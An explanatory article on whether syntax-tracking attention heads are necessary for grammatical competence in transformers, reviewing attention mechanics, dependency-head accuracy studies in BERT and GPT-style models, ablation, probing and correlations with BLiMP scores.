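# Are attention heads that track syntactic dependencies necessary for grammatical competence in transformers?

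## What does it mean for an attention head to be necessary for grammar?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017). Their characteristic part is the attention head, a small unit that sets how much each word in a text draws on every other word. In trained models, some heads link words much as a grammarian would, for instance a verb to its subject. Whether a model needs such heads to get its grammar right is an open question, partly because "need" has several meanings, so two studies can give opposite answers without contradicting each other.

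### How a head works

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, usually between 10 and 100 (Chang and Bergen, 2023, *Language Model Behavior*). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each position's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so each position carries a running total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream.

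Take the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". At every position a head multiplies the running vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. (The key vector has nothing to do with the word "keys".) The head's score for how much "are" should draw on "keys" is the dot product of the query at "are" with the key at "keys". The head computes such a score for every word, divides each by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Its result at "are" is the average of all the value vectors under those weights. With the queries, keys and values of the whole sentence stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the calculation is

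softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a usable range. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a region where its gradients are too small for training to change much.

Each layer runs several heads in parallel, eight in the original design, each with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues describe the next step as placing the heads' results side by side and multiplying them by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals giving each head its own slice of that matrix and adding up the products. Leaving aside a rescaling step, attention changes the running vector x at a position into

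x + W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + … + Wₕrₕ

where rᵢ is the result of head i and Wᵢ its slice of the output matrix. Taking out one head deletes one term and leaves the other heads of the same layer exactly as they were. Later layers do change, because they read the altered total.

A transformer's feed-forward layers process each position separately, so only attention can carry the plural of "keys" to the position where the model picks the verb. Without any attention, a model could predict the next word only from the current one. The design therefore makes some attention necessary for agreement at a distance. Researchers dispute only whether the heads have to line up with grammatical relations. The plural could instead travel in hops through the words in between, or in small portions through many heads, none of which attends mainly to the subject.

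### Dependency relations

Dependency grammar represents a sentence's structure as directed links between pairs of words, with each link labelled by the type of relation (Jurafsky and Martin, 2021, *Speech and Language Processing*). The sentence about the keys comes from *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016), a study of an older type of network. In that paper's diagram, a link labelled nsubj, for nominal subject, connects "are" directly to "keys". Other links connect each "the" to its noun and "cabinet" to "keys", which it modifies.

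An attention head produces one row of weights for each word. Here is an invented row for "are":

| The | keys | to | the | cabinet | are | on | the | table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The largest weight falls on "keys", so this head points from the verb to its subject. The softmax exaggerates differences, so a lead of about 1.8 in the scaled score gives "keys" six times the weight of "cabinet". The head then passes on mostly the value vector of "keys", which may or may not encode that the word is plural. What the head copies depends on a separate set of matrices, since the attention weights determine only where the information comes from.

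A single row of attention weights is weak evidence that a head tracks syntax. "Keys" stands four places before "are", so a head that always attended four places back would produce much the same numbers. Researchers usually guard against this by comparing the head with a positional baseline, which is the accuracy reached by always guessing the most frequent relative position for a relation. A head counts as a syntactic head if its strongest attention matches a given dependency relation more often than that baseline does.

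The count also depends on the annotation scheme. Universal Dependencies, a widely used scheme, avoids treating forms of "to be" as the centre of a sentence. In "Bill is from California", an example from its *cop* guideline, both "Bill" and "is" attach to "California". By the same rule, "keys" would attach to "table", and the invented attention head, which is correct according to Linzen and colleagues' diagram, would be counted as wrong.

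### Masked and left-to-right models

Transformer language models come in two main varieties. A masked model learns to fill gaps. The best-known is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). Its training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, hides most of them behind a placeholder, and has the model recover the originals from the words on both sides. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. A left-to-right model, also called autoregressive or causal, learns to predict the next token, and its heads can attend only to the current position and earlier ones. Designers enforce this by setting the scores of all later words to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. In the invented row, the cells for "on the table" would be empty.

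In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a left-to-right model has to choose "are" while it is at "cabinet", so no head can attend from the verb yet. A head that retrieves the subject's number must attend from "cabinet" to "keys". A dependency happens to link those two words here, but in "The keys to the cabinet of the director are on the table", the last word before the verb, "director", depends on "cabinet". A head could therefore be solely responsible for agreement and never qualify as a syntactic head for subjects. A head that attends from "are" to "keys" acts too late to influence the choice of that verb, though it may help with later words. A masked model avoids this problem because its heads can attend to "keys" from the placeholder in the verb's position.

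This affects how widely the evidence applies. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models and found that 30% of the results came from BERT alone, and 58% from BERT and its variants. Left-to-right models have dominated the research only in later years.

### How researchers measure grammatical competence

Linguists usually reserve "competence" for the knowledge that underlies a speaker's use of language, and call the use itself "performance". Critics have used this distinction to dismiss language models as irrelevant to linguistic theory, which Millière (2024) considers premature in *Language Models as Models of Language*. Experiments on attention heads use a more modest definition of grammatical competence, which is a model's preference for grammatical over ungrammatical wording, as measured by behavioural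 tests.

Subject-verb agreement is the classic test. An English verb agrees with its subject however many words separate them. In "the keys to the cabinet are", "cabinet" is an attractor, a noun between the subject and verb that differs from the subject in number. A model that followed the shortcut "agree with the most recent noun" would produce "is". Sentences with attractors are useful tests because ordinary text rarely exposes this shortcut. Linzen and colleagues trained a network on only the common nouns of each sentence, in order, and it still got the verb's number wrong only 4.2% of the time. An experimenter who removes a head and then tests the model on ordinary text could therefore easily miss a loss of syntactic ability.

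Researchers usually test grammatical competence with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one detail that makes one of them ungrammatical: "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". With a left-to-right model, they can check whether "are" gets a higher probability than "is" after "cabinet", or they can compare the probabilities of the two whole sentences. The two methods can disagree because the probability of a whole sentence also depends on the words after the verb, which may make the grammatical sentence more probable even when the model prefers the wrong verb. A masked model does not assign a probability to a sentence directly, so researchers hide each word in turn and add up the log probabilities of the hidden words. This sum is called the pseudo-log-likelihood.

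The standard collection of such pairs is *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), which has 67 sets of 1,000 English minimal pairs, in 12 groups. Besides agreement, the groups cover topics such as reflexive pronouns ("Many girls insulted themselves", not "herself") and the limits on forming questions ("Which bikes is John fixing?", not "Which is John fixing bikes?"). A model's score is the share of pairs in which it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

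Templates generate the sentences, which keeps the contrast clean, but *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the sentences for their low structural diversity and often implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues themselves caution against treating a good score on one phenomenon as proof of human-like knowledge, and recommend comparing several related sets first.

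Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) use a stricter scoring rule in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They pair "The key to the cabinet" with "The keys to the cabinet" and give credit only if the model picks the right verb after both. A model that always prefers "is" would get zero under this rule, but would be right half the time if each sentence counted separately.

### Pruning and ablation

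Calling a head necessary is a claim about what would happen without it. Researchers can't establish that by looking at attention rows or by probing, which means training a small classifier to recover grammatical labels from a model's internal vectors. They have to intervene on the model, and Graichen and colleagues found that only 19% of the work they reviewed did so.

Researchers can remove a head by ablation or by pruning. Ablation replaces the head's output in a trained model with zero or with its average over many inputs, and leaves every weight unchanged. Pruning removes the head permanently, usually while the rest of the model continues training and can adapt.

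If a model still picks "are" after a head is pruned and the model is trained further, then a network that had already learned English could reorganise itself to work without that head. The head may still have been solely responsible for the choice before further training moved that function to other parts of the network. If another model fails after a head is ablated without further training, its other parts could not compensate as they stood, though a little more training might have repaired the damage. Pruning a head can therefore be harmless even if ablating the same head is harmful.

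How much damage counts as necessity is a matter of definition too. Yao and colleagues start from the agreement gap, the average log of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and the wrong verb. Their necessity score is the fraction of this gap that disappears when the experimenter replaces a component's output with its average:

necessity = (gap before − gap after) / gap before

As a hypothetical example, if the gap for the running sentence is 3.0, "are" is about 20 times as probable as "is". If ablating a head lowers the gap to 0.6, the ratio falls to about 1.8 and the head's necessity is 0.8. But the model still prefers "are", so a minimal-pair test would record no loss.

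Yao and colleagues also define a sufficiency score using activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" but replaces the head's output with the output it produces on "The key to the cabinet". The score is 1 if this shifts the prediction toward "is" as much as changing the subject to "key" would. A high score is evidence that the head can influence the choice of verb, but the model might still choose the correct verb without it.

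### Four ways to read "necessary"

The claim that attention heads are necessary for grammar may be about one particular head or about heads of a certain kind as a group. Suppose two heads both copy the grammatical number of "keys" to the verb's position, and either is enough on its own. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, so neither head is necessary, although the model does need one of the two. Tests of single heads therefore can't show that the whole kind is unnecessary. Testing the whole kind requires removing all the syntactic heads for a relation together and comparing the result with removing the same number of other heads, because any network breaks if enough of it is removed.

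A component can also be necessary at different times. It has test-time necessity if a trained model loses the ability when the component is removed. It has learning-time necessity if a model that can never form the component fails to acquire the ability. Neither implies the other. A model might need a head while it learns agreement but not afterwards. Or a trained model might depend heavily on a head even though a model trained differently would have used something else in its place.

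Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, use this distinction to criticize test-time methods in general. They add that intervening on a finished model can make a component look essential merely because other features have become entangled with it. The objection also applies to pruning, even though pruning often involves more training, because the head was present while the model learned. Testing whether such heads are necessary for learning requires an experiment that prevents them from forming, and Chen and colleagues have tried one.

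A head may be necessary for only part of grammar. Six of BLiMP's 67 sets test subject-verb agreement. If removing a head cut a model from perfect accuracy to guessing on all six and affected nothing else, the overall score would fall by only about 4.5 points, even though the model had completely failed at agreement. It is just as easy to overstate a head's importance, because a head that is vital for agreement may have no role in reflexives or questions. Evidence about grammar therefore has to include scores for each phenomenon, and a head can be called necessary for grammar as a whole only if removing it harms performance on all of them.

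In the broadest sense, "necessary" means that transformers in general need syntactic heads, and good behaviour is a poor guide to whether they do. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs two small networks that give identical outputs, at a fixed delay, by different internal mechanisms. It also describes training runs of one language model that differ only in their random starting point but solve the same task with different numbers of heads. Removing heads from a single model therefore provides evidence only about that model. Repeating the experiment over many runs, sizes and designs can support a general tendency, but it cannot prove that every transformer needs syntactic heads, since a model that fails without them may do so because of how it was trained. The universal claim would be much easier to refute, since one transformer that passed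 the grammatical tests without any such heads would be enough.

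## Do attention heads recover dependency relations?

At least in BERT and in translation models from around 2019, attention heads recover many dependency relations when each relation is considered separately. Some heads link an object to its verb, or a determiner to its noun, far more often than word order alone could explain. Searches have not found one head that recovers all the relations in a sentence. The subject-verb relation, which matters most for agreement, is one of the harder ones to recover.

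### From attention weights to a score

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested each of BERT's 144 attention heads as a classifier without extra training. For each word, they took the other word with the strongest attention as the head's prediction and compared it with a treebank, a collection of sentences with known dependency links.

Treebanks link words, but BERT's attention runs between tokens, and about 8% of the words in Clark and colleagues' data were split into several tokens. To get attention between whole words, they summed the attention to a split word's tokens and averaged the attention from them. For example, if the tokenizer had split "cabinet" in two and "are" gave the pieces weights of 0.05 and 0.07, the whole word would get 0.12, as in the invented row for "are" in the previous section. Averaging the two rows for the pieces of "cabinet"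 gives a row that still totals 1, whereas adding them would make the total 2.

They also ignored the special markers that BERT's input contains at its start and between passages. This could matter because over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator marker, so a word's strongest attention to another word might be weak. The score depends only on the ranking, so 0.03 against 0.02 counts as much as 0.71 against 0.12. Clark and colleagues found that ignoring the markers made little difference to most heads' accuracy, so the problem seems minor.

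Chen and colleagues, who needed one number for a whole model, turned the procedure into three formulas. Write αᵢⱼ for the attention from word i to word j in one head. The head's guess at the parent of word xᵢ is

f(xᵢ) = the word xⱼ with the largest value of max(αᵢⱼ, αⱼᵢ)

In the invented row, the attention weight from "are" to "keys" is 0.71. Suppose the weight from "keys" to "are" is only 0.10, the weight from "keys" to "The" is 0.45, and no other word has a weight to "keys" above 0.60. The largest weight to or from "keys" is then 0.71, so the guess is "are", which is correct according to Linzen and colleagues' diagram.

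Taking the larger of the two directions can mark a head wrong even when it has every link right. In a head where every word attends to its own parent, "The" and "cabinet" might each give their parent, "keys", an attention weight of 0.90, while "keys" gives its own parent, "are", 0.71. The formula would then pick one of the dependents as the parent of "keys". Clark and colleagues avoid this by scoring the two directions separately.

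The next formula picks a head for each relation. If R is the set of all links of one type, for instance all nsubj links, then

accuracy(f, R) = (links in R for which f guesses the parent) / |R|

and the best head for R, written f_R, is the one with the highest accuracy. The last formula pools the best heads into an unlabelled attachment score, or UAS, the share of words linked to the correct parent:

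UAS = Σ |R| · accuracy(f_R, R) / Σ |R|

Frequent and easy relations such as determiners raise the UAS. Five links from the running sentence illustrate this. Three attach determiners to their nouns, one attaches "keys" to "are", and one attaches "cabinet" to "keys". If the best determiner head gets all three of its links, the best subject head gets its one, and the best head for noun modifiers misses its one, the UAS is (3 + 1 + 0)/5, or 80%. A plain average over the three relations would be 67%.

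Chen and colleagues call the result an implicit parse, which slightly overstates it. A parser has to work out the relation between two words itself, but here the annotation supplies it. We must already know that the link for "keys" is an nsubj link to choose which head to consult.

### One relation at a time

Clark and colleagues tested BERT on text from the *Wall Street Journal*. For each relation, they compared the best head with a positional baseline. The table shows some of their results, in percent.

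| Relation | Best head | Positional baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessor and noun | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun and noun in a compound | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations, one head | 34.5 | 26.3 |

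The head scores more than double the baseline on direct objects, 13 points above it on subjects, and no better than it on compounds.

In nearly every case, the best results came from the dependent attending to its parent, not the reverse. Clark and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a word has only one parent but may have several dependents. "Keys" has one parent, the verb, but two dependents, "The" and "cabinet", so a head that attended from parent to dependent would have two possible targets.

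The labels also fit the heads less neatly than the table suggests. One of the 144 heads was the best at four relations: adjectives, compound nouns, ordinary auxiliaries and passive auxiliaries. In English, all four usually link a word to one shortly after it that it depends on, so this head may track a broader pattern than any single relation in the treebank.

Larger models gave similar results. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) ran nearly the same test on the 384 heads of BERT-large and on RoBERTa, which has the same design but was trained longer and on more data. In BERT-large, the best head reached 86.4% on objects (baseline 40.5%), 60.7% on subjects (baseline 40.4%) and 84.0% on adjectives (baseline 78.7%).

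RoBERTa scored lower than BERT-large on 14 of the 15 relations that Htut and colleagues list, with 69.3% on objects and 50.2% on subjects, although it is the stronger model on many language tasks. This counts against reading these accuracies as a measure of how well a model knows grammar. The ranking also depends on how links are extracted, since RoBERTa scored higher when Htut and colleagues used a method that builds a whole tree from each head.

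They also fine-tuned BERT-large on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The head accuracies barely changed. The heads may already have been good enough for the task, or the judgments may depend on something else, and the accuracies alone don't show which.

### What the positional baseline rules out

An attention head that finds a dependency with 81% accuracy is barely better than always guessing the next word, if that guess is right 80% of the time. This example comes from *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019), which studied models that translate from English to Russian. It examined the 48 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence. Like BERT, the encoder sees the words on both sides of each word. One model was trained on film and television subtitles, the other on WMT,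 a standard collection of translated text. Each table cell gives the accuracy of the best head, then the baseline, in percent.

| Attention from → to | WMT | Subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| verb → subject | 45 / 35 | 77 / 45 |
| subject → verb | 52 / 35 | 70 / 45 |
| verb → object | 78 / 41 | 61 / 46 |
| object → verb | 73 / 41 | 84 / 46 |
| noun → adjective | 74 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| adjective → noun | 82 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
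| verb → adverb | 48 / 46 | 38 / 33 |
| adverb → verb | 52 / 46 | 42 / 33 |

The noun-to-adjective head in the subtitles model has higher raw accuracy than the verb-to-subject head, but it beats the baseline by only 1 point, compared with 32 for the verb-to-subject head. English adjectives mostly come right before their nouns, and some heads simply attend to a neighbouring word. In BERT, Clark and colleagues counted four heads that put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five that did so for the next token.

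Voita and colleagues suspect that the large difference between the two models on subjects comes from Russian verb endings, which depend on grammatical person. In the WMT data 91% of subjects are third person, compared with only 47% in the subtitles, so identifying the subject is more useful for choosing verb endings in the subtitles. They did not test this explanation. The subtitles model also had more than twice as many training sentences (6 million against 2.5 million), which could account for some of the gap.

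Voita and colleagues counted a head as syntactic only if it beat the baseline by at least 10%, but they don't say whether that means percentage points or a proportion of the baseline. Three of the four adverb entries in the table qualify if it means a proportion, and none do if it means percentage points. Counts of syntactic heads vary widely for reasons like this. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks*, a survey by Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), lists shares from 0–8% of heads in one study to 46% in another, based on different models and criteria.

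A fixed distance is also a fairly weak baseline. A head in which every verb attends to the nearest noun on its left would easily beat any single distance, because it would find the subject in "The keys are", "The keys often are" and "The keys almost always are". It would wrongly pick "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are", but such sentences are too rare in ordinary text for an average accuracy to reveal that the head is using a shortcut.

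In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) scored structural probes separately for each dependency relation. These probes are trained to rebuild a dependency tree from a model's internal vectors. Across a range of model sizes and architectures, most of the differences between relations were explained by the typical distance between linked words, how much that distance varies, and how diverse the parent words are. The study examined vectors rather than attention heads, but a similar dependence on distance would be unsurprising in heads.

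### Whole sentences

Htut and colleagues also looked for a generalist head that could parse complete sentences. They treated a head's attention weights as the strengths of possible links between words and computed the maximum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every word without loops and has the largest total weight. The trees were only slightly better than a right-branching baseline, which links neighbouring words in a chain. Even that small lead is suspect because the method, unlike the baseline, used the correct root of each sentence from the treebank.

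Combining heads works much better. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier that gives every head two weights, one for each direction of attention, and leaves BERT itself untouched. The probability that word i is the parent of word j is

p(i | j) ∝ exp( Σₖ wₖαᵢⱼᵏ + uₖαⱼᵢᵏ )

where k runs over the 144 heads. With only those 288 trained numbers the classifier reached a UAS of 61, compared with 26 for the right-branching baseline. A second version let the weights depend on the two words, using GloVe, a set of ready-made word vectors. It could learn, say, to trust the determiner head when the words are "the" and "cat". This version reached 77.

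Attention accounts for 19 of the classifier's 77 points, since a small network that used GloVe and the distance between the words, but no attention, scored 58. When Clark and colleagues kept BERT's input vectors but randomized its other weights, the same classifier's score fell to 30. The trained attention therefore carries syntactic information that the classifier couldn't have learned from the words alone, though less than a reader might infer from the score of 77.

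The classifier learned from annotated sentences how to combine the heads. *Universal Dependencies According to BERT* (Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček, 2020) used annotation only to select heads and to supply the root of each sentence. With one head per relation and direction, its trees had a UAS of 37.4, compared with 35.5 for a right-branching chain. Single heads averaged 67.8% on non-clausal relations when the treebank supplied the relation. The 37.4 and 67.8 figures come from slightly different annotations, but most of the gap is probably due to knowing in advance which head to use.

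### Picking the best of many heads

Reporting only the best head inflates the score. Suppose all 144 heads had a true accuracy of 50% and a researcher tested them on 100 links. Each measured accuracy would vary by about 5 points by chance, and if the heads' errors were independent, the best head would score around 63%. With 10,000 links, it would score only about 51%. The inflation is therefore greatest for rare relations, which provide fewer links to test.

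Htut and colleagues put a BERT-large with random weights through the same selection, and its best heads scored between 11% and 22%. Its highest score was for clausal subjects, as in "What she said surprised me". All the scores for this relation are multiples of 1/27, so the test set probably had only 27 examples of it. Further training the pretrained model on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, raised the best head's score on this relation from 48.1% to 63.0%, but on 27 examples that is only four more correct links.

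For common relations, picking the best-scoring heads can't explain the results. On objects, the best head scored 86.4% with trained weights and 12.9% with random weights. Limisiewicz and colleagues guarded against selection more cleanly by choosing heads on 1,000 sentences of European Parliament debates and scoring them on a separate treebank. The best single heads still reached 95.2% for determiners, against a baseline of 56.5%, and 84.9% for objects, against 39.2%. Ten annotated sentences were enough to find heads that beat the baseline on non-clausal relations.

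Chen and colleagues apply their formulas to the same sample of 1,000 *Wall Street Journal* documents for both selection and scoring. This probably inflates their pooled score only slightly, because the sample is large and rare relations carry little weight in that score.

### One relation, several heads

The best-head score can also understate what the model's attention captures, because several heads may share one relation. Limisiewicz and colleagues found two heads in BERT that link adjectives to nouns at different distances. One, in layer 3, links pairs at most two positions apart. The other, in layer 7, links pairs that are further apart, such as "stable" and "economy" in "a stable, green economy". Objects showed a similar split between a short-distance head and a long-distance head.

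They therefore averaged the attention of up to four heads per relation. Accuracy for attention from verbs to subjects rose from 62.7% to 76.0%, the largest gain among non-clausal relations. The UAS of whole trees rose from 37.4 to 52.0. Subjects may look hard to recover in the single-head tables partly because no one head covers them.

Some of the 76.0% comes from adapting the annotation to BERT. Limisiewicz and colleagues changed the Universal Dependencies rule for "to be" so that "are", not "table", becomes the parent of "keys", since BERT's heads seemed to link the words that way. Without this and two smaller changes, the figure is 70.1%. The changes are defensible on linguistic grounds, but revising the annotation to match how the heads were seen to behave raises the score.

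A single head can also serve several relations. In a multilingual version of BERT, several heads each served adjectives, auxiliaries and determiners in most of the languages, apparently by attending to the main word of the phrase. Limisiewicz and Mareček note in their survey that several heads may also share one function. An accuracy table can't show whether such heads duplicate one another or divide the function between them.

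English may be a favourable case. With the multilingual model, averaged heads reached 73.2% on non-clausal relations in English, against a baseline of 52.8%, and 72.9% in German, against 42.3%. In Korean they reached 32.4%, below the baseline of 41.8%. In Turkish and Japanese they beat the baseline by 8 and 13 points. Korean, Turkish and Japanese all put the verb last, but Limisiewicz and colleagues suspect that the results are weaker because the model was trained on less text in languages with this word order.

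### Left-to-right models

Fewer measurements exist for left-to-right models, the kind now in general use. According to the survey, 2019 work on GPT-2, an early model of this kind, found that attention followed dependency links most closely in the middle layers. Subject links were more prominent in higher layers, and determiners and auxiliaries in lower ones.

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, adapted Chen and colleagues' formulas to models whose heads attend only backwards. In these models, a link between two words can appear only in the later word's row of the attention matrix, and attention weights differ in scale between rows. The tenth token in a text spreads its attention over ten positions, about 0.1 each on average, while later tokens in a 1,024-token window each give the tenth token only about 0.002. Aoyama and Wilcox got similar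 results after correcting for this apparent advantage for links to earlier words.

They applied the measure to small GPT-2 models of their own and to three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints saved throughout training. UAS jumped abruptly after about 512 million tokens in Pythia and between 16 and 64 million in a two-layer GPT-2. Syntactic heads therefore occur outside masked models too. However, the largest model they tested has 410 million parameters, and they report pooled scores over time rather than accuracies for each relation, so their results can't be compared directly with BERT's figures for subjects or objects.

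The training text seems to influence which heads form. Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, trained small GPT-2 models on altered versions of English Wikipedia. In some versions they shuffled the function words, such as determiners and prepositions, or moved them away from the edges of phrases. Models developed heads specialized for function words when these words were frequent, reliably marked a type of phrase and stood at its edge, as they do in natural English. This may help explain why BERT's heads recover determiner relations so well.

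Other recent research on left-to-right models does not make the comparison with treebanks. Yao and colleagues, who also study Pythia, find agreement heads by intervening at the last word before the verb.

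## Does finding dependencies in attention show that the model uses them?

The BERT attention head that best tracks objects links 87% of them to their verbs, but this doesn't show that BERT needs those links to predict words. They may be a by-product of training. Chen and colleagues compare such by-products to spandrels, which in evolutionary biology are traits that look essential but arose as side effects of something else. A head can also be useful for something other than the grammar it seems to track. English verbs don't agree with their objects, so if the object head is useful, it is probably for something other than agreement.

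### How much information a large weight moves

An attention weight is only one factor in what a head passes on. In the notation of the first section, word j adds αⱼWvⱼ to the running total at "are", where αⱼ is its attention weight, vⱼ its value vector and W the head's slice of the output matrix. The size of this contribution is

αⱼ · ‖Wvⱼ‖

In the invented row for "are", "keys" has a weight of 0.71 and "cabinet" has 0.12. Suppose Wv has length 0.2 for "keys" and 3 for "cabinet". Multiplying weight by length gives a contribution of 0.14 from "keys" and 0.36 from "cabinet". An accuracy table would list this as a correct subject link, although the head moves about two and a half times as much from "cabinet", the wrong noun, as from "keys".

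The word at a position is also an unreliable guide to the information stored there. If earlier layers have passed the plural number of "keys" to the position of "cabinet", a head could get the correct number by attending to "cabinet" instead of "keys".

In 2019, researchers disputed whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks, an older design than transformers, with one attention layer on top, for tasks such as classifying reviews. The weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance. For many texts, they also found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith deleted the largest weights and rescaled the rest, and they often had to delete many before the classifier changed its decision.

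Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative attention weights separately for each text while keeping the rest of the network fixed, so a trained model might never produce them. They trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention, then gave either the original or the new weights to a simpler classifier that couldn't read context by itself. The classifier did better with the original weights, so those weights did contain information about the task.

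That defence supports the claim that attention is informative, which is weaker than the claim that every large weight matters to the prediction. The experiments also apply only partly to transformers. A recurrent network can pass information between words without attention, so it is less surprising that its attention weights can change without affecting the prediction. In a transformer, only attention can pass information between words, though a second head may carry the same information.

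### What a probe can learn by itself

The best-head probe from the previous section has no trained weights, so it can't memorise which words tend to be subjects. Most probes are trained classifiers, and they can. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this problem by giving probes a second task with no linguistic content. For dependency links, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules, which were to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. If "keys" drew the third rule, its "parent" in the running sentence would be "table", and in every other sentence it would again be the last word. A probe can only get this right by memorising the rule for each word. Then

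selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on vectors from ELMo, a recurrent language model. The bilinear probe compares two words' vectors using a single learned matrix, and the others are small neural networks. With default settings, the dependency results were as follows, in percent.

| Probe | Real links | Random rules | Selectivity |
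|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The probe with one hidden layer learned arbitrary rules slightly better than English syntax, so its 92.3% score is very weak evidence about ELMo. Randomly switching off some inputs during training raised the bilinear probe's selectivity to 16.7. A plain linear probe reached a selectivity of 26.0 for parts of speech.

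Selectivity is also flawed because the random rule depends only on which word is present, which a model's vectors encode. A high control score may therefore partly reflect the vectors and not the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Control tasks have nevertheless remained standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents them as the baseline for probes. They can show that a model's vectors contain syntactic information, but not whether the model uses it.

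### Do better parses go with better grammar?

Chen and colleagues studied the MultiBERTs, 25 public BERT models that share a training recipe but differ in their random starting points. They found no significant correlation between a model's UAS, measured with the best-head probe, and either its loss (its error at filling gaps) or its BLiMP score. If models relied on the syntax that researchers read out of them, models with more readable syntax might be expected to score higher on grammatical tests such as BLiMP.

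The statistics they print can't be ordinary ones. They give R² as −2821 for the loss and −317 for BLiMP. R² compares a prediction's squared errors with the spread of the data around its mean:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

The R² of an ordinary least-squares line can't be negative on the points used to fit it, because a flat line through the mean already scores zero. An R² of −317 means that the squared errors add up to 318 times the squared deviations from the mean. Values like these could arise if someone used the UAS values directly as predictions of the BLiMP scores, without fitting a line, but Chen and colleagues don't explain the calculation. The scatter plots are therefore better evidence than the printed R² values.

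Even with correct statistics, the comparison would be weak, because 25 runs of one recipe hardly differ. Restricting the range of one variable shrinks a correlation. In the simplest case, if the full correlation is r and the spread of UAS shrinks to a fraction u of its former size, the new correlation is

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With a true correlation of 0.8 and a fifth of the original spread, this gives 0.26. In a sample of 25, a correlation must be about 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test would probably miss even a true correlation of 0.8. The null result shows that small differences in UAS are a poor way to choose between finished BERT models. But none of the 25 models lacks syntactic heads, so the result can't tell us what would happen to a model without them.

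*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) avoided this narrow range by comparing 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one were left-to-right models, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. Seven were encoders, such as RoBERTa, and four were T5 models, which combine an encoder with a left-to-right decoder. Agarwal and colleagues probed the models' internal vectors, so their results concern the syntax that can be read from a model in general and bear only indirectly on attention heads.

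They trained three kinds of syntactic probe. The structural probe learns a matrix B such that

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of links between words i and j in the dependency tree

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the words' vectors. In Linzen and colleagues' diagram, "The" is two links from "are", by way of "keys". The second probe is a variant with a more constrained matrix, and the third predicts each word's parent. A fourth, non-syntactic probe served as a control. It estimates the distance between the GloVe vectors of two words of the same part of speech. If this probe predicts grammatical performance as well as the others do, the cause may be the general quality of the model's vectors.

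For each probe, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a straight line across the 32 models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · (probe score) + error

When they added the control probe's score as a second predictor, no syntactic probe significantly predicted accuracy on BLiMP as a whole. The structural probe did best, with a slope of 0.133 (p = 0.117), and the parent probe had a slope of zero.

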